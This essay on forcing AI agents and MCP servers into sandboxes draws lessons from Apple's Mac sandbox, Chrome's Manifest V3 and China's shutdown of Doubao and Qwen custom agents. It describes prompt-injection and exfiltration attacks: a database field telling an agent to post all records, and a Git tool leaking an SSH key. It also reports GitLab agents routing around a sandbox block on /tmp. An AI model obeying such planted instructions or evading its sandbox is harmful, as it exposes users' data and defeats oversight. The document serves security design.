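| Compliance in the store | 93.5% of free apps, later 99.1% of a smaller sample | Over 85% of maintained extensions by May 2024; Google then removed the rest | Outside measurements for Apple; Google's own figures and schedule for Chrome |
| Exit | Developers can offer apps on a website | Users have to change browser | Companies' announcements; no count of departures |
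| Lost functions | Free access to files, control of other apps | No significant loss in blocking display advertisements; some other functions gone | Developers' accounts and Apple's documentation; one experiment and one qualitative study for Chrome |
| Security gain | Unknown | 44% of old malicious extensions failed after conversion and changes | No measurement for Apple; a laboratory test for Chrome |
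| Delay | Seven months | About two and a half years | Published deadlines |
| Rule-maker's interest | Commission on store sales | Revenue from advertising | Known businesses; any effect on the decision is inference |

Apple's and Google's compliance figures look similar but result from different kinds of rule. Apple controlled what entered its store, and an app that stayed out could still run on any Mac. Google controlled the browser, so an old extension stopped working even for people who had already installed it. Neither figure includes software that disappeared, so full compliance in a store could mean that developers adapted or that those who wouldn't adapt left.

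This also explains why developers responded so differently. Atlassian could leave Apple's store and keep its Mac users, but makers of Chrome extensions had no similar option, because over two-thirds of people on the web used Chrome, by EFF's account, and most would not change browser over a technical dispute. uBlock Origin's developer could keep offering the original on Firefox but had to build a different version, uBlock Origin Lite, for users who stayed on Chrome. In August 2024, the original had about 34 million Chrome users and Lite had about 300,000.

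The delays did some good in both cases. Apple used the time to add entitlements and a way for apps to regain access to files, and Google restarted its timetable only after it had added missing functions. But the repeated postponements also gave developers good reason to wait, since anyone who rewrote an extension in 2021 did so before several of the improvements existed.

The evidence on security is the weakest part of the record. Apple's sandbox limits what a hijacked app can reach, so it has very likely prevented some damage, but the Mac studies counted sandboxes rather than security incidents. For Chrome, researchers tested old malicious extensions but didn't compare how many people were harmed before and after the change. Claims that either migration made users much safer therefore rely mainly on how the restrictions ought to work.

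Both companies stood to gain from more control. Apple takes a share of sales in its store, and Arment pointed out that only store apps could use iCloud, which gave developers a reason to stay. But the sandbox rule drove some paid apps out of the store, so it is hard to explain as a way to earn more commission, at least in the short run.

Google's conflict of interest is more direct, because it sells advertising and was restricting the programs that block it. *Privacy vs. Profit* considers two explanations, that Google was protecting its advertising revenue or that it wanted safer extensions so people would trust Chrome more, and concludes that outsiders can't tell which is right. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, think the motive matters less than the method. They argue that Google didn't ban any ad blocker but decided what people may block in their own browser by redesigning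 an interface, and that users had no formal way to challenge that decision.

The Frankfurt measurements are evidence against the claim that Google crippled ad blocking, at least for ordinary pages in late 2024. They don't resolve the complaint about Google's control. Google raised the limits on blocking rules after developers objected, and it could lower them again.

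## How would a forced migration change agent software?

If a platform owner or a law forced local agents into sandboxes, MCP servers would probably need the most changes. Most popular servers use the network, read files and take settings or secrets from the user's environment, and a strict sandbox blocks all of this. Coding agents would need fewer changes, since the leading ones can already sandbox shell commands. Some work would probably move from laptops to hosted sandboxes, and many products would come to depend on a few companies' software. These are inferences from earlier migrations and from studies of agent software, because nobody has yet forced agents in general into sandboxes.

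### Who would have to change

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) measured what access MCP servers need. The researchers chose the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars from a directory of about 6,000, downloaded 296, and had an AI agent read the code and list the access each one required. By that count, 83.1% made outgoing network connections, 79.6% read environment variables, 74.1% read files and 49.3% wrote them. A strict sandbox would therefore stop most of these servers from working until somebody granted them permissions.

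That person may be hard to find. The researchers sent their lists to 96 of the projects for the maintainers to check, but 74% did not reply. People can ignore such a message and still maintain their software, but the low response rate suggests that many maintainers would miss a deadline.

A skill is a set of written instructions for an agent, sometimes with scripts attached. The instructions would not need to change, but a script that downloads data would fail if the sandbox blocked network access. Editor extensions normally have the same access as the editor, so a rule that covered them would require editor makers to sandbox each extension or the whole editor.

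Harness developers would have to bring hooks and MCP servers inside the sandbox. Anthropic already lets users do this by running all of Claude Code in its open-source sandbox runtime. But it calls the runtime a beta research preview and warns that the configuration format may change. On Linux, the runtime lists the files to protect only at launch, so it doesn't protect hooks in a repository that the agent copies later. A mandate would expose people to these gaps even if they had never chosen to use beta software.

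Operating-system owners would have to supply a sandbox and promise to maintain it. Microsoft has gone furthest. Its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes light isolation for coding agents and a separate Windows session, with its own user account, for long-running agents. Employers can require isolation through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, but they would also have to stop staff from running agents elsewhere. Anthropic points out that a team that stores a container configuration with its code has only set a convention, because Claude Code will still run outside the container.

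### A trial run on Windows

Microsoft is already testing a strict default for some MCP servers. Windows has a registry through which agents can find servers, and Microsoft promised in *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) to list only those that met baseline security criteria. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025 furthering Windows as the premier platform for developers* (2025) added that Windows would run listed servers in a contained environment by default and send all their communication with agents through a proxy.

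In the preview version, Microsoft runs each contained server in a separate session. The server can use the internet, but it can't read the user's files without consent or reach the user's credentials. For a server to qualify, its author must supply an `.exe` program, package it in Microsoft's MSIX format and include a manifest that lists every tool the server offers. For bundled servers, Microsoft requires this list to match exactly what the server reports when it runs.

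This would be a lot of work for many authors of MCP servers. Bühler and colleagues cite a count in which 93.3% of the servers were written in JavaScript or Python. Authors normally distribute such programs as scripts, and they would first have to turn each one into an `.exe`.

Developers can use a simpler format called an MCP bundle, but Windows can't yet sandbox bundles. According to Microsoft, agents can't reach directly installed bundles through the registry unless the user turns on "Reduce protections for agent connectors". Windows always sandboxes packaged servers, so a developer who wants access to the user's own session has to leave the server unpackaged. Microsoft offers the setting for testing and may change it before release, but a mandate with the same gap would give developers a reason to avoid the secure format.

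### A server that reads customer records and posts to chat

Suppose an employee asks an agent every Monday to find customers with lapsed subscriptions and post the list to the sales team's chat channel. A colleague has written a small Python MCP server for this job that runs on the employee's laptop.

This server might face a strict default like the one in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), which calls for every MCP server to run in a container or virtual machine, with read-only files except in named folders, a network allowlist, and no credentials or environment variables from the host.

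| What the server needs | Why | What happens under the strict default |
|---|---|---|
| The database password, in an environment variable | To log in | The variable is missing |
| A connection to the database | To find lapsed customers | The sandbox blocks it |
| The chat token, in a file in the home folder | To prove who is posting | The file is missing |
| A connection to the chat service | To post the list | The sandbox blocks it |
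| A log file in the home folder | To record what it did | The sandbox refuses the write |

The server would first stop because it had no password. Once the employee supplied it, the database connection would fail, and then the post to the chat service would fail. Someone who hit these errors one after another might well give up and allow all network access. The server's author has three better-defined options.

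A forced migration could require developers to declare the permissions their software needs. In Bühler and colleagues' system, AgentBound, a server's developer lists general abilities, such as making outgoing connections, and the user then approves particular addresses, folders and variables. The server's code stays the same. Two of the researchers spent a total of 16 hours writing these lists by hand for 48 servers, or about 20 minutes per server. AI-drafted lists matched theirs exactly for 28 of the 48. Most of the differences were permissions the AI had left out, which could make a server fail.

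The employee could also use the code editor VS Code, which can sandbox a single MCP server and limit it to named domains. According to VS Code's *MCP configuration reference*, this works only on macOS and Linux, and the setting is missing from the portable configuration format that Copilot reads. VS Code also approves a sandboxed server's tool calls automatically, so the employee would no longer see a prompt before customer records went to the chat service, a transfer the sandbox permits.

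Declared permissions would not stop every leak. A malicious customer could hide instructions in a database field for the agent to post every record to a channel that outsiders can read. Both connections would be on the approved list. AgentBound had the same limitation in tests. It blocked servers that contacted unapproved addresses, but did not block one that instructed the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers through a permitted tool.

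**One option is to use a broker**, a program outside the sandbox that holds the password and the token. When the server requests the lapsed customers, the broker logs in to the database, runs the query and returns the result. Claude Code's cloud sessions already protect Git tokens this way. The internet company Cloudflare offers something similar in its hosted sandboxes, where a developer's code can add a credential to a web request after the request leaves the sandbox.

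Database connections often don't use web requests, so the company would probably have to write that part of the broker itself. The broker could then allow only one query and one chat channel, which would stop the malicious customer's instructions from exposing every record. But the company would have another program to maintain, and an attacker who broke into the broker would get both secrets.

The chat connection may be easier to replace. Slack hosts its own MCP server, and VS Code can connect to it once the user signs in through a browser, so the laptop would no longer need a chat token in a file. However, the agent would have to pass the customer list from one server to the other, so the records would normally go through the model, whereas the old server could have posted them directly.

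The author could distribute the server outside the controlled channel by sending colleagues an installer. They could then turn on reduced protections in Windows or add the server directly to their agent's settings. This would work if the platform owner controlled only its registry, much as Mac developers could leave Apple's store. It would fail if the operating system or the employer blocked uncontained servers.

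Companies that handle customer data have the strongest reason to pay for a broker. A volunteer who publishes a free server would probably declare its permissions if that took 20 minutes, but stay outside the channel if complying meant rewriting the server.

### More work in hosted sandboxes

Some companies would run agents elsewhere rather than convert their laptops. Microsoft already sells Windows 365 for Agents, which gives an agent a cloud computer separate from the employee's own. Cloudflare customers on a paid plan can run an agent in a Linux sandbox with its own virtual machine. Akamai's *An AI agent sandbox for agents that write and run code* advertises a similar service, still a technical preview, in which each step must finish in about a minute. These products appeared without a general mandate, but a mandate would give their makers many more potential customers.

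Moving the agent doesn't remove the need for permissions. Cloudflare's basic example starts with no internet access, so a command that installs packages fails there too. The setting that turns on internet access allows every destination, and a developer who wants to limit them has to write code. In the database example, the company would also have to let a computer outside its office reach its customer records, which could be a worse risk than the one it was trying to remove.

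Small developers might benefit from not maintaining their own sandbox, but they would have to pay for one and trust another company with their files. People who run free agents and models on their own computers would gain the least.

### Relying on the same few components

A mandate would probably also lead many products to use the same sandbox, because building one is difficult. GitLab already runs its flows inside Anthropic's open-source runtime. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)* uses the same runtime as its reference for Mac and Linux but accepts alternatives. On Windows, OpenClaw now uses Microsoft's MXC, as Copilot does, and NVIDIA has built a version of OpenShell on it.

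Sharing a sandbox has security benefits, because more people examine the code and one repair can protect several products. But a single flaw can expose all of them, and each product has to be updated separately to get the repair. A company could buy agents from two vendors to spread its risk without realising that both used the same sandbox.

GitLab's experience also shows that a shared component needs adapting. Its first rules let agents write to the project folder and to one folder inside `/tmp`, the usual place for temporary files on Linux. According to GitLab's *Allow /tmp writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow*, models naturally also used the rest of `/tmp`, and when the sandbox blocked them, they copied repositories into the project folder instead. GitLab then let agents write anywhere in `/tmp` and moved the sandbox's settings to a protected folder. Every company that adopted the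 runtime might have to discover such behavior for itself.

### When the rule-maker sells an agent

Microsoft sets the conditions for the Windows registry, supplies the sandbox and sells the tools that administrators use to enforce it. It also sells Copilot, which competes with the agents that would have to follow Microsoft's rules. The company could favour Copilot without banning competitors, for example by creating a permission that only Copilot needed or by approving its own servers faster.

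Nothing in Microsoft's documents shows that it has done this. The preview includes other developers' servers as well as those that come with Windows, and OpenAI and other agent makers are working with Microsoft on MXC. But Microsoft could change these choices.

Gamba and colleagues extend their criticism of Manifest V3 to technical standards in general. They argue that once a company or industry body has settled a political question in a specification, anyone who objects must first show that there was a choice. They compare ad blockers with recommendation systems, automated financial advisers and spam filters, and find that products can improve while users lose influence. For example, large email providers now keep much more spam out of inboxes, but outsiders can no longer examine or challenge the filtering rules as they could when volunteers ran public blocklists.

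Gamba and colleagues use these cases to derive three conditions for effective challenges. People must be able to observe a system's behaviour without the company's help, run alternatives on infrastructure the company doesn't control, and use a formal process to dispute decisions. They find that MCP's governance lacks the third condition. Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Anyone can propose a change, and the discussions are public, but users' organisations have no formal standing and no way to contest an outcome. The foundation's governing board consists of large members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

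The argument about MCP is weaker than the one about spam. Gamba and colleagues write that membership tier decides the outcome of proposals, but the powers they list for the board concern budgets, investments and membership, not individual technical changes. They also acknowledge that the protocol is young and its choices can still be challenged.

The paper doesn't discuss a sandbox mandate, but its argument would apply to one. One of its examples is an agent that builds and maintains a personal browser with a full ad blocker. If a platform's sandbox had no permission for installing a new browser, the developer couldn't make that agent work, even if nobody banned it.

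The security reply is that an unrestricted agent may serve an attacker instead of its user. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found good evidence of this danger in *My Credentials, Please*, for which they catalogued 21,097 MCP servers and tested a selection of those they could run. One of these, Anthropic's Git server, had a tool for adding files to the next commit that accepted paths outside the project. An attacker who influenced the path could make the tool add a private SSH key. When the agent then asked to see the pending changes, the server returned the key. A user who approved both steps would have seen two ordinary Git operations.

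Huang and colleagues planted fake credentials outside the files that each tool should need. They tried the attack with and without a sandbox, and ran a normal task inside the sandbox. In 150 cases, the attack worked only without the sandbox, and the normal task worked inside it.

The study overstates its results when it concludes that isolation reliably stops such attacks without disrupting normal use. It counted only cases that passed all three tests, so the 150 cases don't show how often a sandbox would have broken something. The tests also ran on Macs and used a separate policy for each tool, which a rushed migration might not have time to write. The study still shows that a well-fitted sandbox can block attacks on flaws that approval prompts miss, even in a server made by the company that created MCP.

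The security evidence supports having a boundary, and the argument from Gamba and colleagues is about who sets it. A platform owner could address much of both concerns by turning the sandbox on for everyone, publishing its rules and letting the computer's owner run software outside it. This would not fully satisfy both, because an attacker might persuade the computer's owner to run software outside the sandbox.

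### Doubao and Qwen withdraw their custom agents

Users can lose agents quickly when a new rule arrives, as happened with two Chinese companies in July 2026. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen let people create custom agents, such as tutors or companions, with a name, a task and a style of speaking. The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* reports that Doubao has over 300 million monthly users, though not all would have used this feature.

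The rules on humanlike AI services that China issued in April took effect on 15 July. Chen (2026) reports in *Are we human?* that Doubao told users on the night of Friday 3 July that its agents would go offline on 15 July, 12 days later. The next morning, Qwen gave users six days' notice that it would disable humanlike and user-created agents on 10 July, and said its other agent functions would end on 15 July.

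The companies treated users' data differently. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, report that Doubao's users could view and export their agents' information and conversations until 15 October, when the company would delete this data. According to Qwen's notice, users would lose access to their settings and past conversations after the shutdown. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026) reports protests over lost chat histories.

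The companies seem to have withdrawn more than the rules required. The rules cover services that offer sustained emotional interaction and exclude workplace assistants and educational tools that don't. A custom agent for planning lessons might have been allowed, but the companies would have had to sort permitted agents from forbidden ones. Money may also have mattered, since UDN's *中國15日實施AI服務新規 豆包千問智慧體功能下架* cites an analysis that such agents used a lot of computing power and earned little. It also reports that Doubao directed users to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app. Doubao's notice mentioned only product adjustments.

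A sandbox rule would restrict what an agent's tools can reach, whereas the Chinese rules concern how a service affects people emotionally. Doubao and Qwen also ran the agents on their own servers, so nobody could keep using an old version. If a sandbox rule made a local agent stop working, the user's project files would still be on the laptop. Anyone who had moved to a hosted sandbox would be closer to the position of Doubao and Qwen users, because the supplier would hold the working environment and perhaps the only copy of its history.

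### Designing the transition

A platform owner should finish the permissions before it sets a deadline. It could start by running popular MCP servers in a mode that records what the sandbox would block without blocking it. GitLab might have found its agents' use of `/tmp` this way before customers did. The permissions also have to be narrow. When a user of the Windows preview lets one server read a folder, every other server used by the same app gets access too. A developer who replied to Bühler and colleagues wanted a server to receive only the environment variables it used.

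The notice period should start when those permissions are ready, since developers who convert earlier may have to do the work twice. A year seems reasonable for servers that need new packaging or a broker. The platform owner should also tell users directly which of their tools will stop working, because many tool authors may not respond. Hosted services should offer an export that users can open elsewhere.

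Agent platforms can sandbox existing software more easily than Apple or Google could. AgentBound can run an unmodified MCP server in a container and apply a list of permissions that the server's author did not write. A platform owner could do this for abandoned servers and let users add any permissions the list missed. That would be better than switching off all old servers on one day or exempting them permanently, which would give them an advantage over new competitors.

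Some exemptions would still be necessary. A backup tool has to read almost everything, and a company may depend on an internal server that nobody has time to rewrite. Each exemption should cover one named program and expire unless somebody renews it. The platform owner's agents should need the same exemptions. If the platform owner refuses a developer an exemption, the developer should be able to appeal to someone outside the platform owner's company.

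People who control their own computers also need an override they can find and understand. Windows places its reduced-protection setting under the advanced system settings and doesn't limit it to one server. An employee who turned it on for the customer database could forget about it and later install a malicious bundle. A safer override would apply only to the database server, show a warning whenever that server ran, and leave approval prompts on. An employer could lock it on work computers, but people at home could still use it.
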